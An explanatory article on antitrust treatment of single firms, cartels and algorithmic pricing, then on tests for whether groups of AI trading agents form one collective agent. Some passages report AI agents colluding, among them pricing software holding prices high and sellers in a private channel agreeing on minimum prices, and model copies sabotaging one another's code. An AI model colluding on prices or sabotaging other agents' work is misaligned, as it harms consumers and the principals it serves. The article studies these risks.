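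The lower courts had asked how separate the two companies were in practice. The jury could consider whether they had separate managers, customers and bank accounts, and how freely Regal set its own policy. List and Pettit would probably find such facts relevant too, because they bear on whether Regal had attitudes of its own. For the Supreme Court, the amount of freedom Copperweld gave Regal didn't matter as long as Copperweld could take it back. By the same reasoning, a company that owned ten AI translators and let them bid against one another for chapters would still be one actor.

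The Court admitted that its rule leaves a gap. Ten shop owners who agree to raise their prices break section 1, but a company that buys all ten shops and raises prices just as much does not, though customers are equally badly off. Section 2 of the Act covers single firms, but only if they monopolise a market or threaten to. The authorities can also challenge the purchase of the shops. The Court defended the difference by arguing that hard competition by one firm can look like a restraint of trade, so judging everything a firm does would discourage it from competing. It considered an agreement between rivals more suspect because it removes "independent centers of decisionmaking".

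### Thirty-two football teams

The National Football League consists of 32 separately owned teams. In 1963 the teams formed a joint company to license their logos, and in 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences. Reebok won a ten-year licence to make headwear for every team. American Needle, which had been making team caps, lost its licence and sued. Two lower courts ruled that the teams were a single entity when they licensed their logos. One of the courts pointed out that no team can produce a football game alone.

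The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The teams all gain from a popular league, but each is an independently managed business that competes with the others for fans and players. They could also compete to license their logos, since a shopper who buys a New Orleans Saints cap may not buy an Indianapolis Colts one. The teams had shared most of the licensing revenue equally or given it to charity, but they could leave this arrangement and had sometimes tried to.

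The Court held that the question is whether the teams' agreement joined separate economic interests that would otherwise have led to independent decisions, not whether the teams seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense". By this test, even a single company can be a vehicle for a conspiracy. In an earlier case, a group of mattress makers controlled a company called Sealy and used it to divide up their sales territories. The ruling against the football teams did not make their licence to Reebok illegal, because a court still had to weigh the licence's benefits against its harms.

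The league might well be a group agent by Pettit's standards, since its members vote and can authorise others to act and speak for them all. The Court did not need to deny this. A well-organised cartel is more likely to be a group agent than a loose one, but it is also better at raising prices, so it would be perverse to exempt it from conspiracy law.

### Undertakings in European law

European competition law applies to "undertakings". The EU's Court of Justice held in *Höfner v Macrotron* (1991) that an undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status. Several companies can make up one undertaking. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, judges presume that it decisively influences the subsidiary's conduct, and treat the two as one unless the companies can prove otherwise. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Copperweld* (1984), a parent and its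 wholly owned subsidiary always count as one when a plaintiff claims that they conspired with each other.

Counting Copperweld and Regal as one actor freed them from liability for conspiracy. The EU also uses this classification to impose liability. If a parent and its subsidiary count as one undertaking, the European Commission, which enforces competition law, can fine the parent when the subsidiary joins a cartel.

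### Why tacit collusion is usually lawful

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One owner raises the price by five cents, and the other matches the increase to avoid a price war. Customers pay more, but the owners have not agreed to anything.

American judges look for a "meeting of minds" or a similar commitment to a common plan. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how plaintiffs can show such a commitment without direct evidence. They need "plus factors" as well as parallel prices, because each firm might have chosen its prices independently. These factors include a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a competing firm, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two often prove little. The petrol stations have a motive to keep prices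 high, and each refrains from undercutting the other, even though neither has promised anything.

Section 2 doesn't usually apply either, because neither station is a monopolist. The owners are too separate to count as one firm and have not agreed to act together. It is also hard to see what a judge could order them to do, since she can forbid them to discuss prices but can hardly forbid an owner to look at the sign across the road. Pricing programs that learn to avoid price wars without communicating raise the same difficulty.

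### How shared software can supply an agreement

The petrol stations' legal position changes if both owners send their confidential plans to a consultant who tells each what to charge. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, imagined a consultant named Bob who does this for a whole market. She argued that if Bob isn't allowed to do it, an algorithm probably isn't either.

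Lawyers call such a scheme a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The consultant is the hub, and his dealings with each seller are the spokes. To prove price-fixing of this kind, plaintiffs must also show a rim, meaning an agreement among the sellers themselves.

*Cornish-Adebiyi* concerns casino-hotels in Atlantic City and Rainmaker, a pricing program owned by the software company Cendyn. Hotel guests allege that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private data on prices and occupancy. The program combined the hotels' data and recommended room rates, which went straight into each hotel's booking system. The hotels allegedly accepted these rates 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override them, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did.

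The guests also argue that the hotels acted against their own interests. A casino-hotel loses more than the room rate on an empty room, because a guest would probably have gambled. Yet the complaint states that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell 8% while room revenue rose about 22%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, though general inflation would account for some of that rise. A senior Cendyn employee had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

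A district court dismissed the complaint, and on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal.

| District court's objection | Third Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| The hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years | The alleged conspiracy lies in how they later used it |
| The complaint does not show that the software pooled their data | The complaint does allege an exchange of data, and the guests cannot explain private software in detail before they see the evidence |
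| Each hotel could reject the recommended rate | Firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they sometimes depart from them |

The judges had to assume the guests' allegations were true, so they did not find that the hotels had conspired. They sent the case back to the district court, where the guests will need evidence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

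In August 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a case about Cendyn's software and hotels in Las Vegas, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts. Holland & Knight (2026) instead sees an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if it alleges that rivals gave the software company sensitive private data, which the company pooled to recommend prices.

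Critics of the lawsuit asked whether petrol stations using the same Excel formulas are conspiring too. The Third Circuit replied that the guests alleged much more than shared software. They alleged that each hotel gave up private data, received a price based on everyone's data, and was confident that the others would not undercut it. They also alleged that Rainmaker operated as "a single decision-maker or hub" for most of the market.

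In *Copperweld*, a single decision-maker was a reason to find no conspiracy, because Copperweld owned Regal. With the hotels it helps to show one, because they have different owners and keep their own profits. A thousand bakers who each ask a copy of the same language model what to charge are more like the users of Excel, unless the model's developer uses one baker's private data to advise another.

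### RealPage and the new state laws

The best-known dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' private data to align rents. RealPage settled in November 2025, so the case produced no verdict on its conduct. The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025).

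The settlement bans the use of competitively sensitive information in RealPage's software to set rents (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). RealPage must also stop training its models on active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The same court approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and later entered a final consent judgment for another landlord, LivCor.

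Some states have passed laws without waiting for courts to settle the matter. New York has restricted algorithmic rent-setting since 15 December 2025, though Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports several lawsuits against the state's new pricing laws. Connecticut has also banned some algorithmic rent-setting. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry but is less strict, as JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* explains.

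California regulates any "common pricing algorithm", which Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Nobody may use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or coerce someone else into adopting its recommendations, though the law doesn't define "coerces". The law also makes some conspiracy claims easier to bring.

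Lee's simulated markets show how much this leaves out. If four rival firms each used a copy of the same model and gave it their competitors' prices, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But if they had not conspired or been coerced, they would break neither rule, however high their prices were.

### Collective dominance

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position, which several undertakings can hold together even if they never agreed to anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, call this collective dominance. It arises when legally independent undertakings act together on a market and can behave largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers.

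Formal links between firms, such as owning shares in one another or having directors in common, may lead them to act as a "collective entity". In other cases, the structure of the market lets them follow a common policy without any agreement.

The Commission lists four conditions for this second possibility. The firms must be able to reach a shared understanding and monitor one another, something must deter them from departing from that understanding, and outsiders must be unable to defeat the arrangement. The last three conditions come from *Airtours v Commission* (2002), in which an EU court overturned the Commission's ban on a merger between British tour operators. Lee's markets would meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

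| Condition | Lee's simulated markets |
|---|---|
| The firms can reach a common understanding | Some markets settled at high prices without communication |
| Each firm can see what the others do | Every firm saw every price |
| A firm expects to gain nothing by breaking ranks | Doubtful, since some firms rarely responded to undercuts |
| Competitors and customers cannot defeat the arrangement | No new firm could enter, but customers could refuse to buy |

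In collective dominance cases, the European Commission may accept the prospect of a return to normal competition as a sufficient deterrent, without proof that anyone has made or carried out a threat. But rivals have little reason to fear retaliation from a firm that has stopped reacting to them. The concept is therefore a better fit for sellers who reward and punish one another than for programs that keep prices high because they have learned badly.

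According to the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, pricing algorithms from online platforms or other third parties may help firms coordinate even when the firms differ in size or costs, which normally makes coordination harder. AI may also let firms monitor one another in markets that would otherwise be too opaque. The Commission concedes that it and other authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

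Even then, the firms break the law only if they abuse their dominance, for example by signing exclusive contracts with every booking site so that a new hotel cannot find guests. One firm's conduct can be enough if it is part of the common policy. The guidelines cover abuses that exclude competitors. Excessive pricing is a separate kind of abuse, but the same test of dominance applies.

### What the legal categories show about agency

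These categories assign liability, and they don't have to match the number of agents. The clearest example is collective dominance, where European law treats firms as separate undertakings that jointly hold one dominant position. These two descriptions are consistent if the first determines whose conduct the law examines and the second determines how much market power lies behind that conduct, though they would contradict each other if both were meant to count agents.

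Still, American judges had to explain why some companies cannot conspire with each other, and they relied on two of the features that separate firms from markets. Copperweld could direct Regal, and it stood to gain or lose from everything Regal did.

| Example | Unified control | Shared interest | Treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copperweld and Regal | Yes | Complete | One actor |
| Football teams licensing logos together | For licensing | Partial | Several actors in concert |
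| Atlantic City hotels, as the guests describe them | Largely, through the software | Partial | Several actors in concert |
| Petrol stations that follow each other's prices | No | Partial | Separate actors, usually without liability |

The reasoning in *Copperweld* resembles List's test for group agents. Once we know that Copperweld owns Regal and can overrule it, an agreement between them explains nothing further about what Regal does. The football teams are different because we can't explain why each team would give up the right to license its own logo without knowing what it gains.

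But firms that the law treats as a single actor need not form a group agent. In the Court's comparison, the driver alone decides where the horses go. If Copperweld's managers made every decision for Regal, Regal would be no more a separate agent than the baker's shop is.

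## Tests for whether a population of AI traders is one agent

The ownership records a court can check would not show whether traders with different owners had begun to pursue a shared goal of their own. An experimenter could test this more directly by changing something in the population and comparing the result with what a single agent would have done.

Safety researchers have a practical reason to want such a test, since a group of AI agents may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, calls this possibility emergent agency and lists it as one of seven risk factors. The report also describes three ways for groups of AI systems to fail: agents with shared goals may not manage to cooperate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when they shouldn't, as in price-fixing.

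A group's new abilities and new goals call for different evidence. If several agents broke into a computer that none could have broken into alone, the group would have a new ability, but the goal might belong to the person who directed them. Orderly behaviour that nobody asked for doesn't show that a group is one agent either. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that conformity and something like collusion arise fairly often among AI agents without instructions, but people also conform and collude without becoming one agent.

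### A behavioural definition

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent when we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally towards a goal. This test is similar to Dennett's test for individuals, but is stated mathematically.

They distinguish what an agent does from the policy it follows. A shop's price today is something it does, and its policy is the rule that produced the price. Let *s* be the shop's policy, and let *c* be its context, meaning everybody else's policies and the way the rest of the world works. The shop is an agent with utility function U if, in every context *c*, its policy satisfies

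E[U | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[U | *s′*, *c*] for every alternative policy *s′*.

No other policy would give it a higher utility on average, whatever the circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use this standard of rationality, but they allow for others.

This definition alone makes everything an agent, even a stone, because if U gives every outcome the same value, every policy is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy differs between at least two contexts. A thermostat with a fixed rule fails this condition. If somebody crossed its wires so that "on" cooled the room, it would still switch on whenever the room was cold, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would soon learn to do the opposite. The condition is stricter than List's definition, which may admit thermostats, but looser in that it depends only on behaviour and does not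 require representations.

### Comparing a group with a single agent

To apply the definition to a group, Jørgensen and colleagues use two models. The low-level model includes every member, and the high-level model replaces some of them with a single decision-maker. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns individual results into group results, such as ten separate sales into a total. The other, ω, turns a change to the members into a change to the group. The high-level model is a faithful abstraction if, for every change *i* that ω covers,

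τ(low-level result after *i*) = high-level result after ω(*i*).

Where chance is involved, the two sides of the equation must have the same probabilities. The equation must also hold when nobody changes anything. A group is then a collective agent if the decision-maker that replaces it is a non-trivial agent.

The test's result can depend on which changes we try. Suppose the high-level model of the ten-person bicycle market contains one agent that wants the largest possible total gain.

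| Change | Bicycles the traders exchange | Bicycles the single agent would reallocate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| The $65 buyer will now pay only $40 | 2 | 2 |
| One dealer acquires all five bicycles and must charge everyone the same price | 2 | 3 |

An observer who changed only what people were willing to pay would conclude that this market is a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that we might intuitively see a market of buyers and sellers as a collective agent, even though its members have different objectives. They let whoever applies the test choose what to change. For AI traders, the changes should include ownership and private incentives, because a goal doesn't belong to the group if it disappears when one trader finds a way to profit from ignoring it.

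### A goal that neither part has

Many machine-learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic's is to predict accurately, so neither has the objective of maximising the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can send a fishing boat north, where it would catch 3 tonnes of cod, or south, where it would catch 5. Once the critic has learned to predict these catches, the actor sends the boat south. If the cod move and the northern catch rises to 6 tonnes, the critic revises its prediction and the actor sends the boat north. Together they behave like one agent that wants fish. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a model with one reward-maximising agent is a faithful abstraction of an actor and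 a critic.

The proof also explains why the whole system seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard method for reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram implies that neither part has one. In the high-level model, the incentive belongs to the combined agent.

The ferry company's decision market has a similar structure, with the traders as critics and the leasing code as the actor. However, refunds can distort its prices, and a good critic's predictions would not have this distortion. An ordinary prediction market has critics but no actor.

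### Members that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, each member whose behaviour makes up the group's decision keeps the same policy whatever policies the others follow. Second, the high-level model preserves every distinction in the information behind that decision. Third, every change to the group corresponds to some change to its members. Under these conditions the group can't adapt its policy either, which a non-trivial agent must be able to do.

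The condition about information prevents an unchanged policy from looking like adaptation. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C, but the high-level model records only whether the room is below 25°C. If somebody starts leaving the windows open, the heating will be on for more of the time recorded as "below 25". The thermostat will seem to have changed its policy, even though it hasn't.

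Gode and Sunder's random programs followed fixed rules and captured almost all the gains from trade. Under the proposition's conditions, the programs together do not form a non-trivial agent, however efficient their bidding is. Language models are harder to classify. A model with fixed weights always uses the same rule to turn text into action, but it can adapt during a long negotiation because the text changes. Whether the proposition applies may depend on whether we treat each offer or the whole negotiation as a single decision.

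### Countries that vote on pollution

To measure how closely a group resembles an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The high-level model treated each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced the benefit *a* for some citizens, as a tax on pollution might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' utility functions.

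The table compares the model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the original level of pollution.

| Voting rule | Model's average error | Baseline's average error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote extends the second-price auction. It selects the pollution level with the highest total utility, as reported by citizens, and charges each citizen for the costs their vote imposes on others. Each country therefore maximises a single sum, so the 95% result is mainly a check that the method can find an agent where we would expect one. The result for the median vote is more informative because that rule does not add up citizens' utilities. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone, so a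 country has no stable goal to discover.

These percentages measure how well the high-level model predicts, not whether we need it. Jørgensen and colleagues already had a complete model of the citizens. They point out that treating countries as agents is still useful when the low-level model is slow to compute or nobody understands it. But by List's standard, a convenient model is weaker evidence of agency than an explanation we can't do without.

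### Coordination in a guessing game

Experimenters who can't intervene can look for signs of coordination in records of what the agents did. Riedl (2025) developed such a method in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* and applied it to a guessing game.

In the main experiments, ten agents each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what the others had guessed. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 250 and everyone guesses 30, for a total of 300. If everyone then guesses 20, the total is 200, and if they all go back to 30, it is 300 again. They would succeed if five moved to 20 and five stayed at 30, but identical agents will struggle to split this way.

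Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, a light on a staircase may have a switch at each end. Someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the light is on, but someone who sees both can. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(V<sub>*t*</sub>; V<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Σ I(X<sub>*k*,*t*</sub>; V<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

V is the gap between the group's total and the target, and X<sub>*k*</sub> is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do in total, counting each guess separately. If the light is equally likely to be on or off and nobody touches the switches, S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. But if two agents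 always copy each other and either one predicts the outcome perfectly, S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The measure can therefore miss synergy in a group whose members duplicate one another, so Riedl also tested pairs and trios of agents.

Riedl then compared the scores with those from scrambled records. One kind of scrambling broke the link between guesses and the agents that made them. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's habits but disrupted the agents' alignment with one another.

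Groups with plain instructions showed synergy over time but little coordination between agents. When Riedl gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality traits, the agents began to differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented one another in pursuit of the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that performance improved only in groups that had both differences between members and integration.

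Riedl describes the most coordinated groups as goal-directed units, but the experimenter had given every agent the same goal. Synergy can also arise between opponents. Suppose two children each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Knowing who won requires seeing both coins, but the children don't share a goal. Riedl's method could similarly detect that traders' actions fit together without revealing whose purposes this serves.

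### Two office markets

Anthropic's Project Deal was partly an experiment in replacing human traders with AI agents. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend, and the agents did not check back with them before closing a deal. In the market whose results counted, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

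Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. When Opus sold an item in one of these two markets and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in the other.

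A group agent that wanted the best total result for all 69 people would have had no reason to take advantage of a weaker negotiator, since a higher price only moves money from one participant to another. The agents seem to have acted as separate traders even though they all ran on Claude models. They were instructed to do so, so the experiment doesn't show what copies would do without a principal to represent.

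Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then met on an open trading floor to pitch the books and negotiate swaps. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. Agents agreed with their participants about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, but the market fell short because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

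Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could get one, though the site does not report how many.

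These concessions resemble what members of a group agent would do, but there are simpler explanations. The organisers wanted everyone to take home an enjoyable book, and the agents may have adopted that aim. The agents may also have guessed that their principals would want to be kind to colleagues. One participant in Project Deal had told Claude he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". An agent that gives up a book for this reason is serving its principal well.

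### Three interventions

Better tests would put the interests of individual traders in conflict with a supposed group goal. An experimenter could, for example, offer one trader a private bonus for doing something that hurts the others. In a market, the trader accepts if the bonus exceeds its own costs. A group agent would try to prevent this, as a company does when a supplier bribes one of its buyers.

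Anthropic has tried something similar with copies of one model, though not in a market. Three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They did not know about one another at first, and they soon began to sabotage one another's work. Older models mostly settled the conflict by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The copies had incompatible goals and acted as separate agents even when they reached a truce, since a truce is an agreement between separate parties.

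Another intervention is to replace a member with one that wants something different. If someone who would pay only $40 replaces the $100 buyer in the bicycle market, two bicycles change hands instead of three. But a company's bread still reaches its Leeds bakery if a driver who dislikes Leeds replaces one who loves it. The experimenter should also replace any leader, such as an orchestrator. If the group's aims change with the leader, they were probably the leader's aims.

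The most revealing test may be to offer the group a gain at one member's expense. Suppose ten agents sell bicycles for ten different owners. If one agent withdraws its bicycle, its owner loses $10 and each of the other owners gains $5, for a net gain of $35. An ordinary trader would refuse to withdraw, but a member of a group agent would agree, or the group would have some way to make it comply.

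The offer needs some safeguards, because ordinary traders might accept it for other reasons:

- **No payments between agents.** Otherwise, the other nine could simply pay the first agent to withdraw.
- **No later rounds.** An agent might accept a loss now because it expects a favour in return.
- **A comparison with outsiders.** If the agent would make the same sacrifice for nine strangers, it is generous to everyone, and its choice is not evidence of a group goal.

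Even a real group agent might not pass every time. Company managers, for example, sometimes buy expensive desks with shareholders' money. Experimenters should therefore measure how often members put the group first, and how large a loss they will accept to do so, instead of relying on a single trial.

### An open marketplace and a price cartel

The table applies these interventions to an open marketplace, where agents represent different principals, and to an explicit cartel that sets quotas and fines members who exceed them.

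| Intervention | Open marketplace | Price cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Offer one member a bonus for hurting the others | **Prediction:** it accepts if its principal gains | **Prediction:** the cartel threatens a fine, which may or may not be enough |
| Replace a member | **Known:** in Project Deal, weaker replacements got worse terms for their own principals | **Prediction:** the newcomer inherits a quota and the cartel's plan continues |
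| Offer a group gain at one member's expense | **Partly known:** some agents in Project Swap made concessions, for unclear reasons. **Prediction:** agents for strangers usually refuse | **Prediction:** the member agrees if the others compensate it, and agrees without compensation only if the cartel is a strong group agent |

More is known about sellers that collude tacitly. Prices fell when Keppo and colleagues made one of two patient sellers impatient, and when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with new partners. Both results are consistent with the sellers being separate agents whose high prices depend on each seller's incentives and habits.

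Researchers could test marketplaces on a larger scale with Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which hundreds of agents can search, negotiate, make proposals and pay one another at the same time. *Magentic Marketplace* reports that leading models could produce good results for participants under ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. The agents were also vulnerable to manipulation and favored speed. Good results would not make such a market an agent, but an experimenter could test for agency by changing one agent's payoff and seeing whether the others acted to protect the total payoff.

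Microsoft also describes closed platforms, where one company tightly controls how agents interact. The results would be harder to interpret there than in an open market, because an agent's sacrifice might only reflect the company's rules.

The sellers that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's private channel would be good subjects for a cartel test. They all had the same wholesale cost, so none had to give up sales for the group to earn more. An experimenter could raise one seller's cost in the final round, forbid payments between sellers, and tell them that their joint profit would be highest if that seller withdrew. If it kept selling, it would be acting like an ordinary member of a price-fixing agreement. The case for a group agent would be much stronger if it withdrew but would not make the same sacrifice for sellers outside the group.
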